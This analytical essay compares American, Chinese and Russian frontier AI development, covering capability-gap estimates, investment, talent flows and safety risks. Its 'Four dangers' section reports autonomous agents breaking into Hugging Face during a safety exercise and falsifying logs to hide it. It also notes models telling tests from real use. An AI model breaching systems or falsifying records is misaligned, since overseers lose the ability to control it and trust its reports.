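# Who Leads Frontier AI Research: American Companies, the Chinese and Russian States, and What Their Competition Does to Safety

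## The competitors and the question

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in the world at a given date. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer, whereas most earlier AI programs did one. As of early December 2026, the most capable models come from three American companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Chinese companies are some months behind, and developers in Russia and several other countries are further back.

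Governments treat this ranking as a matter of national power. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* quotes US President Donald Trump telling reporters in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins." People who study the dangers of AI also follow the ranking, because the leading developer is the first to hold each new capability and its risks, and the size of its lead affects how long it can work on making a model safe before another developer overtakes it. This raises the question of whether safety depends on who leads, how large the lead is, or how the competitors behave towards each other. Two terms recur in arguments about this question. Racing means developing as fast as possible because a rival might otherwise get ahead, and pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work and institutions can keep up.

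A third term that can mislead is "superintelligence". In most writing on AI it means a system far more capable than any human, but in US documents on the talks with China it means AI in general. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence" (SI) to "artificial intelligence", and the White House said that Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

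### How developers make a frontier model

Frontier AI research requires chips, data and skilled people. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, depends mainly on the number and quality of advanced chips. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report* (2026), and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Because there are so few suppliers, a government can hope to slow a rival through export controls, which limit the sale or rental of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to foreign buyers.

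*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a leading AI system in stages. They first collect text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful content. In pre-training, a neural network, a large web of simple computing units, processes billions or trillions of examples. When it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between the units. These strengths, called weights, hold what the model has learned. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, developers refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

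Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is a cheaper way to gain some of the same abilities. Because it requires a stronger model to learn from, it cannot by itself advance the frontier, as Bengio and colleagues point out, though it can help others follow.

Developers test a model for both useful and dangerous abilities, repeatedly during post-training and again before release. A developer in a hurry can shorten this testing more easily than pre-training. The tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability.

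Developers release models in two main ways. Customers use a closed model by sending requests to the company's servers, so the company can watch for misuse or withdraw the model. An open-weight model's trained parameters, called weights, are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter it, and its developer cannot recall it. Companies also keep some models internal, and outsiders know little about these, so the best model in a public ranking may not be the best in existence.

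### The competitors

Gul's *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three released new flagship models in November 2026. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to 10 November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Elon Musk's xAI, now also known as SpaceXAI, and Meta are behind them. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 major models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November.

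Other large American firms supply the industry, buy from it and increasingly compete in it. Apple has turned to Google for the models behind its AI features, and Amazon has released its own open-weight model (Shivam, *AI in 2026*, 2026).

China's field is more crowded. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei all maintain families of models, as do younger companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Rankings change quickly. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company, but by September The Korea Times reported it in ninth place. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June with LongCat 2.0, which, according to Gul, the company trained entirely on Chinese chips. Chinese developers are known for open-weight models and American ones for closed models, but there are exceptions, such as Alibaba's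 newest flagship, Qwen4-Max, which is closed. The Chinese state steers the industry through funding, access to computing power and regulation.

Russia relies on a few large domestic firms with close ties to the state. Sber, a majority state-owned bank, makes the GigaChat models, and Yandex, the country's main search company, makes its own family of models. None of the twenty organisations that Stanford HAI lists as producers of notable models in 2025 is Russian. The list is based on a sample chosen by Epoch AI, a research organisation that judges models on technical advances, historical significance or high citation rates, but it still gives a fair idea of where Russia stands.

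The smaller centres are scattered across several countries. South Korea had five notable models in 2025, four of them from LG AI Research. France has Mistral, Canada has Cohere, and India has Sarvam AI. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but the laboratory belongs to an American company, and Stanford HAI counts its models under Google. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have put state money into data centres and national companies such as G42 and Humain.

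### Three meanings of "leading"

Leading in AI can mean having the most capable model, producing the most research, or having the most widespread use of AI. Countries rank differently on each measure.

Headlines about who leads in AI usually refer to capability. Analysts measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The capability gap is the distance between the best American and the best Chinese model, given in index points or in months of progress. The United States is ahead on this measure. The number of models a company produces is a poor indicator of their capability. Alibaba produced eleven notable models in 2025 and Anthropic seven, but Anthropic had the top-performing model in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

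China, however, leads the United States in research output. By Stanford HAI's count, authors in China contributed to 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024, and authors in the United States to 7.3%. Chinese papers also drew 20.6% of citations, against 12.6% for American ones. The United Nations University (UNU) therefore describes two races, one in papers and patents and one in notable models. The publication figures need some caution because the database had no country for 39% of the papers and covers only work in English. The United States still had more of the hundred most-cited papers of 2024, with 46 to China's 41, though its lead was larger in 2021, at 64 to 33. Paper counts also miss much of what matters at the frontier, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts about how they train their most resource-intensive models.

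A third way to rank countries is by use. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used a generative AI product. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore rank highest, although neither has a developer at the frontier. The models people use also vary by country. DeepSeek's market share at the end of 2025 was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus and roughly 43% in Russia, according to the Microsoft estimates in EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world*. DeepSeek was also growing across Africa, helped by partnerships with firms such as Huawei, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft derives its usage estimates from data on its own products, adjusted for countries where those products are less common, and it sells AI services that compete with DeepSeek's.

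SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* adds chips, talent and investment to the comparison. These inputs help to predict who will have the best model later, but a country can have plenty of all three and still trail.

Most arguments about safety depend on capability. A new danger, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer systems, tends to appear first in the most capable model, and the developer of that model decides how to test and whether to release it. A country could publish most of the world's AI papers without facing those decisions. How widely models are used matters more for influence and dependence, and it affects how far the harm spreads once a flawed or dangerous model is in circulation.

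### Four dangers

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people can no longer reliably correct or stop them. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ends in December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in the relevant areas. An incident in July 2026 had some of the same elements on a smaller scale. According to VOA, the American state-funded broadcaster, citing Reuters, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The leader's margin matters here because a developer with a rival only a few weeks behind risks its lead whenever it delays a model it does not understand.

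Misuse by third parties means criminals, terrorists or hostile groups using a model to do harm. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition, and that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. A leader can keep a dangerous capability behind such safeguards only until someone else releases it openly, so its lead over the nearest open-weight developer determines how long defenders have to prepare.

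War between states could start by accident, or deliberately, out of fear. An autonomous system might launch a cyberattack or disable infrastructure and create a crisis that neither government intended. That risk is one reason Washington and Beijing have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents through a direct line, the incident channel. Hindustan Times' *The AI Cold War That Will Redefine Everything*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting, describes Beijing as convinced that falling behind in AI would make it easier for the United States to cut short China's rise. A growing American lead could deter China, or it could persuade Chinese leaders that they must act before the lead becomes permanent.

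Excessive concentration of power is the least well documented of the four. Bengio and colleagues give it no section of its own, and the phrase appears in a foreword by an Indian minister. The worry is that whoever controls a far superior AI could gain economic, military or political power that no court, electorate or foreign state could check. Who leads matters more here than for the other three, because a one-party state, an elected government and a private company answer to different people. A larger lead makes the danger worse whoever holds it.

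A wide lead gives the leader time to deal with loss of control, but it also increases the leader's power. People who most fear loss of control may therefore welcome a lead that those more concerned about concentrated power would want to reduce.

### Companies and states

The common description of the contest as one between American companies and an authoritarian state is partly right. China is a one-party state, and the Wall Street Journal reported that ten government agencies called a leading Chinese AI company in a single month of 2024, all urging it to develop home-grown models. But most of China's leading models come from private firms. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund's side project, and Z.ai is a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Gul says these companies compete as fiercely with one another as with foreign rivals. The state also wants more from them than speed. Chen Yixin, China's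 minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that hostile forces could use AI to threaten the country's political security.

Describing the American competitors as companies has also become less accurate. In 2026 the US government directed Anthropic to restrict access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of their cyber capabilities. It then asked OpenAI to limit the first preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners while officials assessed the model, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

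A state programme, meaning AI development that a government plans, funds or directs, can thus run through private companies as well as government institutes. The useful comparison is how much each government directs and towards what end. In the episodes above, the Chinese government pressed a company to build faster, while the US government held back releases on security grounds. The Russian state comes closer to building its own AI, since a majority state-owned bank is one of the country's main developers, and Russia is the furthest of the three from the frontier.

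## How far Chinese models are behind American ones

By most estimates from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to seven months behind the best American ones. One estimate from the end of the year goes up to nine months. The estimates differ partly because each major release changes the gap. Analysts also use different tests and convert scores into months in different ways, so sound estimates for the same two models can be several months apart. The size of the gap matters politically because people who oppose slowing AI development often cite it.

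### How a score becomes a number of months

Many estimates start from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A plain average of benchmark results would mislead, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models take all of them. The ECI uses item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, each benchmark has two properties. Its difficulty is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and its slope is how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is then:

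score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the observed scores. A model's ECI is its fitted capability. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150.

Anthropic has adopted a similar index, and its predictions give an idea of how well the method works. On Anthropic's scale, a model with slightly under 130 points should correctly answer half the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science. Claude 3 Opus has slightly fewer points than that, so it should score just below 50%. According to scaling01, it scored 50.4%.

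Analysts commonly turn a gap in points into a lag in months in one of three ways. They can count back to the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's score. They can divide the gap by the number of points the frontier gains in a year. Epoch AI estimates this gain at 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Or they can fit a trend line to each country's record scores and measure how many months apart the lines are.

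For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, has 144.60 points in the scores Epoch AI published with its comparison of the two countries. The best American model that day, Gemini 3 Pro, has 153.99. OpenAI's o3 had passed 144.60 on 16 April 2025, which puts V3.2 229 days, or seven and a half months, behind. Dividing the 9.39-point gap by the frontier's rate of progress gives a similar lag, about eight months at 14 points a year and seven and a half at 15.

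The close agreement makes the answer look more certain than it is. The same table gives V3.2 an uncertainty interval of 140.97 to 147.18, a range the frontier takes about five months to cover. By September 2026, Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores at 146.47 for V3.2 and 153.06 for Gemini 3 Pro. Dividing the new gap by 14 points a year gives about five and a half months instead of eight. Counting back still leads to o3 and a lag of seven and a half months. The fitted line for record-setting reasoning models, all of them American, passed V3.2's new score in early May 2025, about seven months before V3.2 came out.

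The date of measurement matters as much as the method. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which has 145.26 points in the earlier table, came out on 25 July 2025, a little over three months after o3. No Chinese model beat it by more than a fraction of a point during the rest of the year, so the lag behind o3 kept growing and reached seven and a half months in December. Epoch AI gives four months as the smallest gap in its series, which fits counting from Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the last leading American model that Qwen had overtaken.

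A new release can also shrink the lag overnight. In the September 2026 scores, V3.2 was still China's best model on 26 January 2026, more than nine months after o3's release. The next day, Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.22 points. The first American model to score higher was GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the lag fell to less than six months. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they smooth out these jumps, but they can also hide a real change of pace.

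All these methods measure how long ago the United States had what China has now. How long China will need to reach the current American level is less certain. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In July, the analyst scaling01 projected that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a 90% range of roughly nine to 14 months. By the same analyst's trend lines, the backward-looking gap was only six months. The two figures would agree only if both countries advanced steadily and at the same rate.

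### The lag from 2023 to summer 2026

Epoch AI compared the best American and Chinese scores day by day from 2023 to December 2025, treating scores less than a point apart as equal. Every frontier model in that period was American. Chinese models lagged by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024. By December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3.

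In the first half of July 2026 the lag was again about seven months. China's best model was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, with 153.55 points in Epoch AI's table, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had passed in December 2025. On 16 July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 157.33 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level on 5 March, so the lag fell to 4.4 months. The best American model on the day of Kimi K3's release was Claude Fable 5, with 162.48 points, and dividing its 5.15-point lead by 14 points a year also gives 4.4 months. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max came close to Kimi K3 on 2 August, with 156.42 points, as did an update of DeepSeek's V4 Pro on 13 August, with 155.18.

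Kimi K3 looked even closer to the frontier on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. When scaling01 calculated the model's lag on both indexes, using a preliminary ECI score of about 155.5, the Intelligence Index figures were less than half as large as the ECI ones. The table also gives the lag for the later ECI score of 157.33, with the trend figure read from the American line alone.

| Index | Lag by counting back | Lag by trend lines |
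|---|---|---|
| ECI, preliminary score from scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months | 6.1 months |
| ECI, later score from Epoch AI | 4.4 months | 5.1 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 2.9 months |

Artificial Analysis chooses its benchmarks and their weights by hand. At the time, 58% of the weight was on short programming problems and agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions. Chinese models are strong in both. scaling01 therefore considers the index a good guide to everyday usefulness but a poor one to general capability. Forecasts also depend on which index is used. If the trends of July 2026 continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never catch up on the ECI.

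Some estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. The two comparisons are similar but can differ because some Chinese models, such as Qwen4-Max, are closed. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind the best closed models.

The four-month lag and the 8-point gap do not seem to fit together. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Epoch AI likens the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The lag looks shorter because the analysts used a lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and counted an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if it came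 out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When they instead required the open-weight model to have a higher central score, the lag rose from four months to six. Comparing the four-month figure with the seven-month average for Chinese models could therefore suggest that the gap has nearly halved, when much of the difference comes from the rule.

By the lenient rule the gap had in fact widened slightly, since the average for January 2023 to October 2025 was three months.

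### Estimates from later in 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the gap had narrowed. According to NDTV, it judged that Chinese open-weight models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been about six to ten months. The ECI shows a similar gap for GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, seven months after the first American model to reach its score.

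In September, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, also found a fairly small gap. Tom's Hardware reported the finding under the headline *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, but a later article by the same outlet gives Mozilla's estimate as three to six months.

Estimates from the autumn are slightly higher. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China about six to seven months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* says that across dozens of tests, China's best models do about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. These figures may not be independent, since an index that combines dozens of tests sounds much like the ECI, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

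Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar gap in cyber capabilities, meaning skill at tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. According to that finding, dated 16 October, open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. This is probably the origin of a claim in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Epoch AI found a six-to-seven-month gap "in intelligence" between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. If so, the figure measures one kind of skill and is weak evidence about the gap in overall ability.

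The highest recent estimate, up to nine months, is a conditional forecast from the same Tom's Hardware article. The article starts from Mozilla's estimate of three to six months and argues that the gap could grow to nine if new American chip rules and measures against distillation slow Chinese developers further. It gives no calculation or source for the nine-month figure.

*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times that cites unnamed people familiar with the companies, supports the direction of that forecast. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, and the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. In that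 case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

Slower releases would increase the average lag even if each new Chinese model were as close to the frontier on its release day as the last one. A country's best model is three months old on average if a new one comes out every six months, and six months old if one comes out every 12 months. Slowing from six months to 12 would therefore add three months to the average lag, although other Chinese developers could offset some of that by releasing models between Moonshot's.

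Nine months is also close to an upper limit for the lag in early December 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score nine months earlier, which would be the lag if no Chinese developer had improved on Kimi K3 since July. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the true figure is probably lower. The best-supported estimate for late 2026 is six to seven months, though most of the evidence for it predates the American releases of November.

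The gap seems to have grown much more on the Artificial Analysis index, but Artificial Analysis changed its method during the year. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported 60 points for both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, three fewer than Claude Opus 5. After the change, Tom's Hardware reported 65 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Chinese models did somewhat worse on the tests that had been added, such as one of how often a model makes things up. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 13 points fewer than the older Kimi K3 had, which shows that the old and new scores are not comparable. American models did improve over the same period, but these scores cannot show how much the gap grew.

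### Why some reports say the gap has closed

Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, while commentators have kept describing China as catching up or even winning. One reason is that many reports give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, which calculated a gap of 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. By October, the state newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

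Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report* for 2026 makes the best-known claim that the performance gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", as quoted by the website Tech Jacks Solutions. The report compared ratings from Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from two unnamed models. The best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7%.

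The 2.7% means very little. Arena's ratings work like those of chess players, and only the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. Arena could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing a single prediction, yet the gap would shrink from 2.7% to 1.6%. To interpret a difference of 39 points, it helps to convert it into a chance of winning:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

Voters should therefore prefer the American model's answer to the Chinese model's in about 56% of comparisons, so the two countries are close on this measure. But Arena measures which answers people like, mostly in reply to requests they thought of themselves. Users can like two models' emails and recipes almost equally even when one model is far better at difficult mathematics.

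Percentage gaps on the ECI are just as misleading, because the frontier gains only 14 points a year from a base of about 160, so even a full year's lag is less than 10%. When Kimi K3 came out, it scored 5.15 points below Claude Fable 5's 162.48, a gap of about 3%, but it was more than four months behind. DeepSeek-V3.2's eight-month lag in December 2025 was a gap of 6%.

Percentage gaps make more sense when a benchmark reports the share of questions a model answers correctly, because zero then means no correct answers. But the gap narrows as the leader approaches the maximum score and has little room left to improve, so a shrinking gap may mean only that the test has become too easy.

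### What public scores leave out

Epoch AI notes that public scores may understate the lead of American companies, because the leading ones keep some of their most capable models internal. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch, although scaling01 cautions that this may not have been the final version. Chinese developers sometimes hold models back too. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai delayed publishing the model's weights because of cybersecurity risks. The American lead in unreleased models could therefore be larger or smaller than the public one, though scaling01 guesses that longer safety testing in the United States hides about another month of the American lead.

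Developers can also tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see, and suggests that open-weight developers may work harder on the public ones. Many companies across the industry, not only Chinese ones, buy training data for the benchmarks on which they are behind, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. Interconnects considers GLM-5.3's scores genuine but thinks the model is probably good at a narrower range of tasks than its main American rivals.

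The choice of benchmarks can make a model look stronger than it is, as Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 shows. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. scaling01 found that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic tasks, and that none tested cybersecurity, biology or the handling of very long texts. The benchmarks also included little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the model did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

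Chinese models compare better on cost. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Artificial Analysis tests cost $0.68 per task with GLM-5.3, $0.84 with Kimi K3 and $2.34 with Claude Opus 5. Three attempts with GLM-5.3 therefore cost less than one with Claude Opus 5, which scores only three points higher. Rankings by best possible score ignore cost, so they understate how competitive Chinese models are for ordinary work.

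A low-priced model is not necessarily efficient, because its price also depends on how much profit the seller wants. Kimi K3, by far the largest open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, and scaling01 argues that it also needs more computation to reason through a problem than its American rivals do. A country short of advanced chips could run fewer copies of such a model at once than of a more efficient one. That would matter most if the country wanted to use AI on a very large scale, for example to speed up its own research.

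The most important omission may be reliability on long tasks. Most benchmarks consist of short problems, but the economic and military value of AI increasingly depends on work that takes a person hours or days. Researchers measure this reliability with a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a person if the model succeeds at it in half of its attempts. According to scaling01, the time horizon for software tasks doubles about every four months. If Chinese models follow the same trend six months later, the American time horizon is almost three times as long. When an American model can handle a full working day of programming, its Chinese rival would be able to handle just under three hours.

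Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences in success rate on a long task. Suppose one model gets 99% of steps right and another 98%, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins the result. The two would score almost the same on a benchmark of single steps, but on a task of 100 steps, the first would succeed about 37% of the time and the second about 13%.

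## Where the laboratories, researchers and money are

According to Stanford HAI, American developers produced five notable models in 2025 for every three Chinese ones, and American companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese companies. But China received six AI patents in 2024 for every one that went to the United States.

### Models, papers and patents

Stanford HAI's list of notable models, taken from Epoch AI, has 95 entries for 2025. Fifty are American, 30 Chinese and five South Korean, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong have one each. A model counts for every country where an author's institution is based, so joint projects can be counted more than once. The list shows where serious development takes place rather than who is ahead.

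Companies made 87 of the 95 models, or 91.6%, and universities working alone made one. But universities produced 68.1% of the world's AI publications in 2024, and companies produced 11.5%. China can lead in papers and trail in models because papers and models come largely from different institutions.

Universities cannot afford to work at the frontier, where even one leading system costs far more than a department can spend. Estimates reproduced by Stanford HAI put OpenAI's 2025 compute spending at about $16.3 billion and Anthropic's at about $6.8 billion, including both research and running models for customers.

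Companies also publish selectively. Developers withheld the training code of 80 of the 95 models, and the number of industry papers among the year's 100 most cited fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024. Companies often benefit more from keeping a discovery that gives them an advantage secret than from publishing it. Some Chinese developers are more open. At the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the three best papers, according to AI World.

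Patent counts are an even weaker measure of who leads frontier research. China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1%, but standards differ between patent offices, and a grant does not show that anyone uses the invention. American patents received 52% of the citations that later patents made to AI patents from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents 30%. Citation counts are biased too, because inventors mostly cite patents from their own country and older patents have had longer to collect citations. Patent owners must also publish their inventions, so patents are a poor way to protect a secret training method.

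### Money

Investors put $285.9 billion into private American AI companies in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese ones, according to Stanford HAI. The figures come from the data firm Quid and cover private financing, such as venture capital, for AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. Very large deals account for much of the American total. OpenAI raised $40 billion in a single round in March 2025, more than three times the year's total for all Chinese AI companies.

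The most important omission is Chinese state money. Government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to further state policy, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread over ten years, that would average $18.4 billion a year. Adding that to China's private total for 2025 would cut the American advantage from 23 times to about nine times.

The gap is smaller over a longer period. From 2013 to 2025, private investors put $757 billion into American AI companies and $132 billion into Chinese ones, a ratio of nearly six to one. Adding the guidance funds to the Chinese side reduces the ratio to about 2.4 to one. Stanford HAI puts American federal AI contracts and grants at about $20.4 billion for 2013 to 2024, so including American public money changes the ratio very little. These calculations are rough because the periods do not match, and because Quid's totals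 include makers of drones, robots and medical software as well as developers of general-purpose models.

The comparison also leaves out what established companies spend from their own earnings, which is how Google and Alibaba pay for much of their AI work. Google has announced $40 billion for data centres and other AI infrastructure in Texas through 2027. Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle, Japan's SoftBank and Abu Dhabi's MGX, plans to invest between $100 billion and $500 billion in American data centres by 2029. Microsoft has also pledged $17.5 billion for AI infrastructure in India. Companies can cancel these plans or spread them over more years.

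Whatever the true ratio, the American advantage in money is much larger than a lead of six or seven months would suggest. This is partly because followers spend less, since they can learn from published research and from the leaders' models. Chinese developers also spend far less on wages.

### Researchers

Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States, according to Qian. If many returned to China, the United States would lose some of its best researchers to its main rival. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) looked for signs of this in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

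The study started with a sample of 675 researchers whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS in 2019, when the conference accepted about one submission in five. It used the country of each person's first degree as a rough proxy for origin. In the sample, 100 people had earned their first degrees in China and were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The 87 included 41 company employees and 40 professors.

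The result is close to the historical pattern, in which around 90% of Chinese people who came to the United States for a doctorate stayed. But the study followed only 100 people. If they were a random sample of similar researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%, so the study could miss a moderate rise in departures. It also covers only people who were already in the United States in 2019, so it leaves out those who have since decided not to come.

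A few departures can matter a great deal. One of the ten was Yang Zhilin, who earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to found Moonshot in 2023. Another prominent returnee, Yao Shunyu, is Tencent's chief AI scientist. Some evidence suggests that returning scientists also improve the work of people around them. Stanford SCCEI's *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarises a 2026 working paper on elite Chinese scientists in all fields. It found that one additional returnee at a typical institution was associated with a gain of roughly 17% in the citation-based quality of work by local scientists who had never collaborated with returnees. This may be partly because improving institutions attract more returnees.

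China also trains frontier researchers who have never worked abroad. The Hoover Institution (2026), a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. It found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5%, had spent their whole careers at Chinese institutions. Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* claims that people who never left the country are building China's frontier AI, which is only about half true of DeepSeek. Eighty of the DeepSeek researchers had held an American affiliation at some point, and as a group they were the most cited.

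Most of those 80 now live in China, while 87 of the 100 in the other study stayed in the United States, because the two studies chose their subjects differently. A list of DeepSeek's authors consists largely of people who decided to work for a Chinese company, and it leaves out Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or OpenAI. The Hoover Institution's data therefore show that DeepSeek benefited from American training, but not how many Chinese researchers return.

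The United States has more reason to worry about attracting new researchers than about losing the ones it has. In 2019, 59% of the NeurIPS authors in the sample worked at American institutions and 11% at Chinese ones. When the study's original organisers repeated it in 2022, the American share had fallen to 42% and the Chinese share had risen to 28%. Over the same period, researchers of Chinese origin rose from 29% of authors to nearly half, and more of them were staying in China.

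By 2025, half of the researchers presenting at NeurIPS had begun their careers in China, according to an Economist analysis reported in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The Chinese share seems to have grown little since 2022, although the two studies may define origin differently. The Economist's *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent* adds that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Most researchers in any country do not work on frontier models, so that total is a better guide to future recruitment than to present capability.

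American immigration policy has discouraged some Chinese researchers. Since 2018, they have faced visa restrictions, long renewal delays and discussion of a complete ban on Chinese students, according to Sheehan and Zhuang. Fewer researchers are coming from other countries too. Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, including an 80% drop in the last year. The data exclude people in China and cannot be used to separate the effect of visa rules from that of jobs and investment elsewhere.

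Pay and computing power still favour the United States. Salaries at Chinese laboratories are roughly an eighth of those at American ones, according to Qian, and the shortage of compute leaves researchers in China less free to try new ideas. Chinese companies still recruit abroad. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* describes Ant Group, Taobao and Kuaishou looking for returnees at NeurIPS. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told KrASIA that about 30% of the AI researchers around them go back to China. This is one person's impression, but it would fit a pattern in which early-career researchers move more readily than the established researchers of 2019 did.

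Qian argues that even a real loss of talent would affect frontier progress too little to matter during a deliberate American slowdown. That seems right for a slowdown of a few months, since a new generation of researchers takes years to train. But the loss could matter more for who leads in the 2030s.

### Other centres

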